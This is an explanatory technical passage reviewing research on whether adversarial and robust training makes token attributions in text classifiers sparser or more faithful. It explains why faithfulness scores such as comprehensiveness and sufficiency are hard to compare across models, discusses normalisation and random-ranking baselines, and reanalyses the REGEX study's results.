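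Some robustness penalties spread the weight over many features rather than concentrating it on a few. Granziol showed that for a linear model, a squared gradient penalty is equivalent to weight decay, which statisticians call ridge regression when they use it with squared error. Ridge regression tends to share weight among features that carry the same information. Suppose "wonderful" and "!" always occur together in positive reviews, and each adds its weight to the score. Weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the penalty spreads the weight over both tokens. With ten such tokens, it would give each a weight of 0.1, and deleting the top-ranked one would remove only a tenth of the score.

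### When do attributions become sparse?

Robust training can concentrate or spread the weight, depending on how it measures the size of an attack. When an attacker may change every coordinate separately, robust training in effect penalises the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates), which tends to make some coordinates zero.

Suppose "!" is a slightly weaker signal than "wonderful", so that it contributes 0.8 times its weight while "wonderful" contributes its full weight. The classifier needs a total contribution of 1. Weights of 0.61 on "wonderful" and 0.49 on "!" give the smallest sum of squares, whereas putting all the weight on "wonderful" gives the smallest sum of absolute values.

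*Concise Explanations* and a later theorem extend this reasoning beyond linear models. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves for one-layer models that training against attacks of this kind tends to make integrated gradients sparse and stable. In its experiments on tables of data and on images, deep networks behaved similarly. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. They study a close variant of adversarial training combined with weight decay. As the data and the network grow and the attack radius shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. Among all such classifiers, it picks one that minimises

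$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_* \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\, [f]$$

Here $\mu$ is the data distribution, $[f]$ measures the network's complexity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay relative to the attack. The dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the L1 norm if the attack is bounded in each coordinate, and the L2 norm if it is bounded in Euclidean length.

To test the theory, Lunk and colleagues used Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all of a gradient's coordinates are equally large and 1 when only one differs from zero:

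$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

For small networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships, average gradient sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after coordinate-wise adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant the theorem covers. Larger image networks showed the same trend. Training against attacks limited by length did not increase sparsity, and reduced it at larger radii. Most coordinates of the sparse gradients were very close to zero, but few were exactly zero.

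There is no theoretical reason to expect sparse attributions from double backpropagation or virtual adversarial training, since both measure a shift by its Euclidean length. *SMART* limits each coordinate of the shift separately, so it may favour sparse gradients if its tiny radius has any effect. But those gradients could be zero in some coordinates of a token's embedding without being zero for the whole token. For example, 200 of the 256 gradient coordinates for "film" could be zero, and the word could still have a high score. Limiting the length of each token's shift separately would suit text better, because this penalises the sum of the tokens' gradient lengths, which favours gradients that are zero for whole tokens.

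A sparse gradient can also be unfaithful. According to Lunk and colleagues, the penalty favours gradients that are zero at many inputs and sparse at the rest, which lie on or near the decision boundary. When the gradient is zero, as at $x = 1$ in the tanh example, every token gets a score of zero even though some of them determined the label.

### The direction to the nearest boundary

For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it shows the quickest way to change the label. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and the gradient at an input describes only the piece that contains it. If the nearest boundary lies in another piece, the gradient may point somewhere else. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that robust training reduces this mismatch. ("Normal" here means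 perpendicular.) If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, then

$$\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda \|x - x'\|$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient at the input, $x'$ is the nearest boundary point and $n$ is the boundary's normal vector there. Robust training should lower $\lambda$. It also moves the boundary further away, however, so the bound becomes tighter only if $\lambda$ falls faster than the distance grows.

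Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the gradient at each ImageNet image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. The gap averaged 8.48 for an ordinary network, 0.41 for a network trained against attacks limited by length, and 2.25 and 1.61 for two trained against coordinate-wise attacks. Some of this drop may come from the gradients' length rather than their direction, because robust networks have shorter gradients and short vectors are close together whichever way they point. The team can't have rescaled the gradients to length 1 before comparing them, since two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart.

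They also checked attributions against boxes that people had drawn around the main object. The share of the gradient's attribution inside the box was 0.47 for the ordinary network and 0.60 for the robust one. For integrated gradients, the shares were 0.50 and 0.65. This is evidence that the robust network's attributions are more plausible to people, but not that they are more faithful, since a network may well use the background.

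Etmann and colleagues studied a different alignment, between the gradient and the input itself:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|}$$

For a linear classifier without an offset, this is the distance to the boundary, so a more robust classifier of that kind must have gradients that look more like its inputs. Their double-backpropagation networks followed this pattern on average, although the alignment levelled off on MNIST. Across individual images in an ImageNet network, they found no correlation between robustness and alignment. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared image classifiers' gradients with separate estimates of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness.

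None of this is a reason to expect attention weights to become more faithful. Wang and colleagues analyze only attributions that use the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Attention weights are quantities inside the network, and a classifier can be perfectly stable while its attention weights are highest on the wrong token. If the vectors that an attention layer mixes are all identical, any set of weights gives the same result, so the layer could put 90% of its attention on "film" without affecting the prediction. Scaled attention would not fix this, because the output has the same slope with respect to every weight and "film" would still receive 90% of the total score. The boundary argument doesn't cover scaled attention either, because it concerns slopes with respect to the input. LIME doesn't use gradients, but its linear fit could still improve if robust training made the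 classifier more nearly linear over whole-word deletions.

### From images to text

Robust image classifiers are appealing largely because people can see the difference in their gradients. Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients as pictures, and those of robust networks followed visible features of the image much more closely. In text, an embedding's coordinates have no visible meaning, so adding them up into one score per token doesn't produce a comparable picture.

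Tsipras and colleagues explain the resemblance by noting that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them becomes more like human vision. That reasoning is weaker for embeddings because most points near the embedding of "film", for example, don't correspond to any word, and readers have never had to ignore them.

Whether a feature counts as brittle also depends on which changes are permitted. A shift of 0.01 doesn't turn the embedding of "!" into that of a full stop, so the exclamation mark may be a robust feature, by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, for the film-review classifier that relied on it. Embedding-space training would then do nothing to discourage this reliance, even though an attacker who can edit punctuation could exploit it. Robust training may also make a classifier less sensitive to changes that should affect its prediction, such as deleting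 "not" from "not a wonderful film".

Cresswell (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a review of conflicts between goals for AI systems. Adversarial training often makes learned features easier for people to interpret in images, but not in other kinds of data, where it can make explanations less faithful. Even for images, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports mixed results. Adversarial training usually made gradient maps sparser and more stable when the input changed slightly, but it could make them less stable by another measure, with explanations changing noticeably even though the prediction stayed the same.

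## Can faithfulness scores from two different models be compared?

Comparing raw comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores from two different models is unsafe, even when the models have the same architecture. A comparison of LIME and integrated gradients can use one classifier and delete tokens from the same texts. But testing whether robust training makes attributions more faithful requires comparing an ordinary classifier with a robust one. The two classifiers may respond differently to missing words, which alone can change the scores.

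### Perfect attributions, different scores

Edin and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, illustrate the problem with two linear models:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Each input is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is missing. With all four words present, both models output 1. Each word contributes exactly its weight, so an attribution that lists the weights is perfectly faithful. The table shows how far each model's output has fallen after each deletion, with words deleted in order from the top-ranked down.

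| Words deleted | Drop in $f_1$ | Drop in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The first model scores lower only because it spreads its weight over more words. It also does worse on sufficiency, which Edin and colleagues calculate by deleting the lowest-ranked words first and averaging the drops, so a lower score is better. The first model's sufficiency is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0)/4 = 0.50, and the second's is (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1.0)/4 = 0.35. Robust training can concentrate a classifier's weight on a few features or spread it over many, so it can change both scores while the attributions stay equally accurate.

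How a model combines words also affects its faithfulness scores. Suppose a third model adds 0.7 if either of the first two words is present and 0.3 if either of the last two is. A fourth model adds the same amounts only if both words in a pair are present. The table shows each model's lowest and highest average drop across all possible deletion orders. It also shows the average for a random order, calculated here from the same formulas.

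| Model | Lowest | Random order | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, weight spread out | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, weight concentrated | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$, either word is enough | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$, both words needed | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The best possible ranking for the third model scores lower on comprehensiveness than the worst possible ranking for the fourth. The third model resembles a classifier with backup evidence, such as one that calls a review positive if it contains either "wonderful" or "superb". Backup evidence also helps a classifier withstand word swaps.

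Real classifiers differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared unnormalised scores across models. Newer papers still report the two scores for altered models. Examples are *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which removes attention layers.

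### Normalising the scores

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for the same model and text:

$$NAOPC = \frac{AOPC - AOPC_{lowest}}{AOPC_{highest} - AOPC_{lowest}}$$

The perfect attributions for the two linear models now both score 1, because (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) = (0.90 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) = 1.

Finding the exact limits means checking every order of deletion, and a text of 12 tokens has about 479 million orders. For longer texts, the team uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising orders:

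1. Mask each token on its own and record the drop in output.
2. Keep the $B$ tokens that cause the largest drops.
3. Extend each order by every token it doesn't yet contain, and add the new drop to its running total.
4. Keep the $B$ orders with the largest totals, and repeat step 3 until every token is masked.
5. Divide the best total by the number of tokens to get the upper limit.
6. Run the search again, keeping the smallest totals, to get the lower limit.

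This takes on the order of $BN^2$ runs of the classifier for a text of $N$ tokens, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC score. With $B = 5$, the search took about a minute on BERT for 100 tokens and about ten minutes for 512 tokens, using a data-centre graphics processor. That setting was enough for most datasets, but AG News needed $B = 1{,}000$, perhaps because some words affect the prediction only when several are removed together. Beam search can miss the best or worst order, which makes the estimated range too narrow. If it misses by more on one model than on the other, the comparison is biased again.

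The team applied the method to twelve fine-tuned models and eight attribution methods. To measure how much normalisation changed the rankings, they used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
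|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.47 means that normalisation reversed the order of about a quarter of model pairs, while 0.97 means that it reversed fewer than one in fifty pairs of attribution methods. Model rankings changed more than method rankings everywhere except in sufficiency on SNLI, where the order of the models didn't change. Comparing attribution methods on a single classifier is therefore fairly safe without normalisation. The team recommends normalising even when two models differ only in the random seed used for training.

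Faithfulness scores can still differ widely between models after normalisation. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the assumptions of current attribution methods less well. Robust training would have to reduce this kind of difference.

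Normalised scores still don't have a common chance level. In the table of limits, a random ranking has a normalised score of 0.33 on the model that needs either word and 0.67 on the one that needs both. A score of 0.5 is therefore better than chance for one model and worse for the other. A fair comparison should also report the score of random rankings for each model.

### When a classifier resists masking

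In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers using a different deletion score, called fidelity. They ranked each text's tokens by integrated gradients, then replaced them from the top down with an unknown-word marker until the predicted label changed. Fidelity is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens replaced by that point. If the label never changes, the text gets a score of zero.

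Each cell in the table gives the result for BERT, then RoBERTa. F1 measures accuracy and is averaged here so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | F1 | Fidelity (%) | Texts whose label never changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0 / 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0 / 86.0 |
| Civil Comments, toxic or not | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 |
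| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate on the Wikipedia comments, but BERT's fidelity score was more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of the comments in the validation set were not toxic. Blanking out words in a non-toxic comment doesn't make it toxic, so a classifier that still labels it non-toxic is right. Crothers and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's low score arguably reflects a strength, its resistance to attack.

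The published averages imply that, in the few comments where RoBERTa's label changed, it did so after about 16% of tokens, compared with about 67% for BERT. Counting only comments whose label changed, RoBERTa would have the higher fidelity. The likely explanation is that the two classifiers label a comment differently when it is nearly all blanks. If RoBERTa classifies such a text as harmless, only toxic comments have to change label, whereas if BERT classifies it as toxic, nearly every harmless comment must eventually change. The gap in fidelity would then have little to do with the quality of the attributions.

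A good attribution can also get the worst possible score. In one positive film review, the top-ranked words were "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". Replacing them lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%, but replacing more words raised it to 94.8%. The top-ranked words affected the prediction, but the label never changed, so the fidelity score was zero.

Deletion tests remove the important words from a text, much as the attacks that robust training is meant to resist change them. In a news story about a vote in Venezuela, changing "vote" to "election" moved BERT's prediction from world news to business, and so did masking "vote". A classifier trained to keep its prediction when such a word is changed may also keep it when the word is masked. The training's success would then lower the classifier's comprehensiveness score and make its explanations look less faithful.

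The effect could also be the opposite, because robust training may make a classifier rely on fewer words. Whether resistance to deletion is good depends on the task and the text. If "wonderful" is the only sign of approval in a review, deleting it should change the prediction, and a classifier that stays confident without it is probably relying on something irrelevant.

Crothers and colleagues point out that a classifier's confidence alone can also change the score. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a logit advantage of 6, and deleting "!" reduces this to 3. The probability falls from 0.998 to 0.953, a drop of 0.045. If we divide all the logits by 3, the same deletion reduces the advantage from 2 to 1 and the probability from 0.881 to 0.731, a drop of 0.150. The predicted labels and the relative importance of each token in the logits stay the same, but the drop more than triples. Robust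 training often changes confidence, so researchers should match the two classifiers' confidence before comparing their scores.

### Text unlike the training data

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that when removing words changes the output of a single trained model, the removal is unambiguously the cause. They therefore think the usual objection to deletion tests is too weak. The objection is that the output may fall only because the remaining text is unlike the training data.

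Their own objection is that the score partly measures things that people don't expect an explanation to reflect. They imagine BERT trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, which never appeared in this training. The classifier's output for that symbol depends largely on pre-training, the random seed and other settings, rather than on what it learned about sentiment. Yet every attribution score based on masking uses that output.

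Crothers and colleagues found that masking tokens moved BERT's and RoBERTa's internal representations away from those of ordinary text, by different amounts in the two models. In short film reviews, averaging about 12 tokens, masking two important tokens was enough to move the representations far outside the usual region. Robust training based on tiny changes to embeddings doesn't prepare a classifier for masked tokens, so a robust and an ordinary classifier may react differently to masking for reasons unrelated to their attributions.

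Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers remove words. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, including deleting the words, replacing them with the mask symbol, setting their embeddings to zero and excluding them from attention. When the same words were removed from SST-2 reviews, zero embeddings reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask symbols did.

They then trained BERT on two copies of each text, one intact and one with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This reduced accuracy on intact text by only 0.7 points on average and made the classifier much better at handling missing words, but it also lowered comprehensiveness scores. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best explanations found by random search scored 55.8 on ordinary classifiers and 31.6 on the specially trained ones. With a stronger search method, the scores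 were 72.8 and 47.8.

This is direct evidence that making a classifier robust to deletion can lower its comprehensiveness score. Hase and colleagues warn that higher scores are not a good reason to prefer ordinary classifiers. It is easier to find words whose removal pushes the predicted probability to an extreme when the classifier has never learned to handle missing words.

### Tests less exposed to these problems

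Comparing an attribution with a random ranking shows whether it finds important words better than chance. But the size of the improvement still depends on the model. For the two linear models, random rankings average 0.625, so the perfect attributions improve on chance by 0.125 and 0.275.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses only the order in which features are ranked. For each input, it checks whether changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one. Both linear models would pass every time, however their weights are spread. But the test doesn't check the features in between, and it doesn't work when one feature can substitute for another. In the model that needs only one word of a pair, deleting any single word changes nothing, so no ranking can pass.

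Another approach is to plant evidence in the data so that researchers know which words the classifier uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this as follows:

1. Choose a rule, such as one new token that means "positive" and another that means "negative".
2. Insert these tokens into copies of real texts, label the copies by the rule and add them to the training data.
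3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check both on new texts that contain the planted tokens. The first should get almost every label right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Count how often an attribution puts the planted tokens at the top of its ranking.

The classifiers trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% in the fourth step, and the others scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 points on average. The counting step doesn't delete any text or depend on how far any probability falls, so its results can be meaningfully compared between two classifiers that have both learned the rule.

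Bastings and colleagues found large differences of this kind. When they planted a single token in SST-2 reviews, gradient times input ranked it first every time for a recurrent network, but only 29% of the time for BERT. Ranking tokens by the length of their gradients worked much better for BERT, finding 87% to 100% of the planted tokens across all datasets and rules. For the recurrent network, this method found only about half of them when the rule involved two tokens.

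The same test could compare an ordinary classifier with a robust one, provided robust training didn't stop the classifier from learning the rule. The results might not apply to real evidence, though, which often consists of many weak clues spread over a long review. The best method also changed with the model and the rule, and all the published figures come from single training runs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that findings from planted data can't be generalised to the classifier and dataset someone wants to study.

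Madsen and colleagues instead trained the classifier to handle masking. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Across 16 datasets, this didn't reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on intact text, though training took about twice as many passes through the data. According to a statistical test, masked texts were almost always in-distribution for the resulting classifiers. They then masked the top-ranked tokens in stages, recalculating the attribution after each stage, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from random masking.

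On SST-2, integrated gradients beat random masking by an average of 31.8 percentage points over the whole process. Ranking tokens by the effect of masking each one alone did better, at 51.6 points. Gradient times input did 3.7 points worse than random masking.

This approach has two drawbacks for testing robust training. Masked fine-tuning is itself a form of robustness training, so adding it to both classifiers might remove the difference researchers want to measure. Madsen and colleagues couldn't show how much masked fine-tuning improved the attributions, because their test is invalid for a classifier trained without it.

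Masked fine-tuning also does not solve the problem of spread-out weights, which affects even linear models that handle missing words perfectly. Madsen and colleagues offer a relative score, which divides an attribution's improvement over random masking by the improvement of an ideal attribution whose first deletion removes all the useful evidence. For the outputs of the two linear models, their perfect attributions would score 33% and 73%. A researcher would therefore need both masked fine-tuning and the normalisation of Edin and colleagues.

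*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pre-training. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens at every level of masking. The model therefore has a learned representation of missing information, but this doesn't help compare existing classifiers that lack one.

Researchers can also fill the gaps with realistic content. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* does this for images, using a diffusion model to reconstruct the masked regions. The score then depends on the reconstruction as well as the classifier. Hase and colleagues tried something similar for text by averaging predictions over BERT's candidate words for the gaps. Accuracy often fell over 10 points more than with the best simpler method, so plausible replacements don't necessarily keep a text close to the kind a classifier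 was trained on.

### Scores that disagree with one another

Different deletion scores can also rank the same two models differently. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary classifier of brain scans with one trained to produce consistent heat maps when an image is flipped or cropped. The second model scored better when they restored the important pixels first (0.78 against 0.73, higher is better) but worse when they deleted them first (0.41 against 0.36, lower is better). A third score, based on removing whole regions, was 0.57 for both. The differences between the models were no larger than the typical variation between test groups. The special training did make the heat maps more plausible, since their brightest point fell inside the tumour 36% of the time, up from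 27%, but there was no clear evidence that it made them more faithful.

Faithfulness scores can conflict even for a single model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to choices that the general definition of faithfulness leaves open, such as which altered inputs to test and how to combine the results. Researchers have to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

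Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *DeepFaith*. They prove that one explanation can be the best on ten such scores at once, and they use it as a substitute for the missing correct answer. Their proof assumes that some set of token scores is the best possible for every collection of deletions. This implies that if deleting one group of words has a larger effect than deleting another, the first group's token scores must have a larger sum.

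The model that needs either word of a pair can't satisfy this condition. Deleting words 1 and 3 has no effect, while deleting words 3 and 4 lowers the output by 0.3, so word 4 must score higher than word 1. Likewise, deleting words 2 and 4 has no effect, so word 3 must score higher than word 2. Words 3 and 4 must then have a larger total than words 1 and 2. But deleting words 1 and 2 lowers the output by 0.7, so words 1 and 2 must have the larger total.

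## Did training with both methods make attributions more faithful?

Training with both methods made DeepLift and scaled attention more faithful on most datasets, but helped integrated gradients and plain attention less. The evidence comes from REGEX, a method that Li and colleagues presented at a workshop in July 2023. It trains a BERT classifier with an input-gradient penalty, virtual adversarial training and a third term that pulls the model's attention weights towards integrated gradients. Most of the published scores rose, but the scores of a random ranking also rose on some datasets.

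### The training objective

With the published weights, REGEX minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{classify} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{gr} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{at} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{kl}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second is $\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{classify}\|_2 + \|\theta\|_2$, the length of the loss gradient plus the length of the vector of all the network's weights. Unlike double backpropagation, it does not square the gradient length. The weight penalty makes it harder for the classifier to shrink the gradient by scaling up its logits. The third term is *SMART*'s smoothing penalty, with the same radius of $10^{-5}$ but two search steps instead of one.

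The fourth term trains the attention weights. For each training text, the method does the following:

1. Compute integrated gradients for the correct label, using 50 steps from a baseline of zeros.
2. Give each token one score, the length of the vector of its coordinates' attributions.
3. Mask the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores.
4. Run the classifier on the original and the masked text, and record the average attention that the first position pays to each other token.
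5. Penalise the KL divergence between each set of attention weights and the integrated gradients.

Step 2 discards the sign of the attribution because a length can't be negative, so a word that counts strongly against the label scores as high as one that counts equally strongly for it. Training takes 2.1 times as long as usual, but the trained classifier runs at normal speed.

### Scores relative to a blank text

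Li and colleagues measured faithfulness with normalised scores from Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class on the full text, $p_{kept}$ on the top-ranked tokens alone, $p_{rest}$ on the text without them and $p_{blank}$ on a blank text. Apart from limits that keep the scores between 0 and 1, the formulas are

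$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{p_{kept} - p_{blank}}{p - p_{blank}}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p - p_{rest}}{p - p_{blank}}$$

Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose the made-up classifier that relied on exclamation marks gives a blank text 0.50 for "positive". Highlighting "!" then scores 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, for sufficiency and 0.55/0.45, capped at 1, for comprehensiveness. Highlighting "wonderful" scores 0.11 for sufficiency and 0.04 for comprehensiveness. REGEX's published scores are averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

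The normalisation corrects for what a classifier predicts when it has no evidence. Carton and colleagues' classifier for detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments labelled an empty comment "no attack", so for harmless comments, an explanation that highlighted nothing looked highly sufficient. Normalisation made its sufficiency score much lower. On a fact-checking dataset, normalisation also removed most of the gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims.

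Dividing by the difference between a classifier's outputs on the full text and on a blank one doesn't correct for how the classifier spreads its weight over words. Edin and colleagues' two linear models output 1 on the full text and 0 on a blank one, so the division changes nothing, and perfect attributions for these models still score 0.75 and 0.90. Edin and colleagues list the REGEX study among the eleven studies their criticism affects, although they did not rescore its models.

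Differences in confidence also remain a problem. In the earlier example, dividing all the logits by 3 more than tripled the drop caused by deleting "!". If the classifier gives a blank text 50–50 odds, normalisation makes the mismatch slightly worse: comprehensiveness is 0.09 before the division and 0.39 after it. The scores also become unstable when a classifier is nearly as confident about a blank text as about the full one, because the denominator is close to zero.

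Researchers still use these scores but define "blank" differently. Carton and colleagues removed all the words, while *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of human-rights judgments, masked them.

### Results on six datasets

Li and colleagues trained classifiers on short film reviews (SST), longer film reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each classifier on its own dataset and, without further training, on two others, which gave 18 combinations. They scored five attribution methods (attention, scaled attention, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLift) and a random ranking.

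On SST, DeepLift's sufficiency rose from 0.42 for an ordinary classifier to 0.71 for REGEX, and its comprehensiveness from 0.25 to 0.52. On Yelp, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rose from 0.20 to 0.64.

The paper's main table includes losses, although its abstract reports improvement in all settings. The comprehensiveness of attention fell on all three Amazon datasets, from 0.14 to 0.12 on digital music, from 0.31 to 0.14 on pantry goods and from 0.26 to 0.22 on musical instruments. Integrated gradients also lost comprehensiveness on pantry goods and musical instruments.

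The scores for the ordinary classifiers match those in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) to two decimal places, so they appear to come from that paper rather than from new training runs. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged scores over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, a mean of 20.5%, compared with 17.2% for REGEX. Keeping or removing fewer tokens usually lowers both scores, so this mismatch probably works against REGEX, though other differences in code or training could have helped it.

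### The random-ranking check

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging an attribution by how far its faithfulness score exceeds that of a random ranking, after finding that scores often rose when a classifier was tested on data from outside its training domain. For their classifier trained on Yelp, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. A random ranking scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift scored 0.04 higher than random on all three datasets.

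On musical instruments in the REGEX study, the sufficiency of integrated gradients rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but the sufficiency of a random ranking rose almost as much, from 0.16 to 0.52. Comprehensiveness fell by 0.10 for both. The REGEX classifier evidently keeps its prediction better whichever words are missing, which raises the sufficiency of any ranking and lowers its comprehensiveness.

The table shows each method's lead over random, calculated from the published scores, for the ordinary classifier and then for REGEX. Each classifier is tested on its own dataset.

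| Dataset | DeepLift, sufficiency | DeepLift, comprehensiveness | Integrated gradients, sufficiency | Integrated gradients, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.04 → 0.41 | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.03 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.04 → 0.46 | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.04 → 0.19 | 0.08 → 0.15 |
| Yelp | 0.06 → 0.47 | 0.04 → 0.53 | 0.02 → 0.18 | 0.04 → 0.13 |
| Digital music | −0.03 → 0.16 | −0.03 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.04 → 0.06 |
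| Pantry goods | −0.06 → 0.27 | −0.05 → 0.37 | 0.02 → −0.03 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Musical instruments | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.03 → 0.40 | 0.01 → 0.06 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

On SST, sufficiency fell from 0.38 to 0.30 for the random baseline but rose for both attribution methods, so a general tolerance of missing words can't explain the gain. DeepLift's lead grew on every dataset, though only slightly for comprehensiveness on digital music. Integrated gradients improved on the first three datasets but barely, if at all, on the Amazon reviews.

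A method's lead over random still depends on the model, but a wider range of possible scores would tend to increase both methods' leads. On musical instruments, DeepLift and integrated gradients had the same lead in comprehensiveness for the ordinary classifier, but only DeepLift's lead was larger for the REGEX classifier. DeepLift therefore seems to rank words better, relative to integrated gradients, for the REGEX classifier than for the ordinary one.

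Li and colleagues suggest that robust training may have aligned the classifier's gradients with the direction to the nearest decision boundary. They didn't test this, and the results don't particularly favour it. The argument concerns gradients with respect to the input, yet integrated gradients and gradient times input, which use those gradients, usually gained less than DeepLift and scaled attention.

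Attention's losses also look different when compared with random rankings. On musical instruments, attention's comprehensiveness fell by 0.04 while that of random rankings fell by 0.10, so attention went from level with random to 0.06 ahead. On pantry goods, attention went from 0.11 ahead to 0.01 behind. It may have copied a poor ranking there, because REGEX trains attention to imitate integrated gradients, which on pantry goods were no better than random at sufficiency and only 0.02 better at comprehensiveness.

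Smoothing may also do little for attention. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) shows that training that makes gradient attributions more stable often fails to stabilise ordinary attention weights. How far an attacker can move those weights depends instead on how strongly the attention layer can concentrate on a few tokens. The paper concerns stability rather than faithfulness.

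REGEX's results were similarly mixed on unfamiliar data. For a classifier trained on SST and tested on IMDB, DeepLift's lead over random attributions in comprehensiveness grew from 0.04 to 0.42 with REGEX. For one trained on digital music reviews and tested on musical instrument reviews, DeepLift was level with random attributions before REGEX and 0.01 behind them afterwards. For one trained on IMDB and tested on SST, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients stayed at 0.33, but its lead over random attributions grew from 0.06 to 0.12 because their score fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

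### Which part of the training matters?

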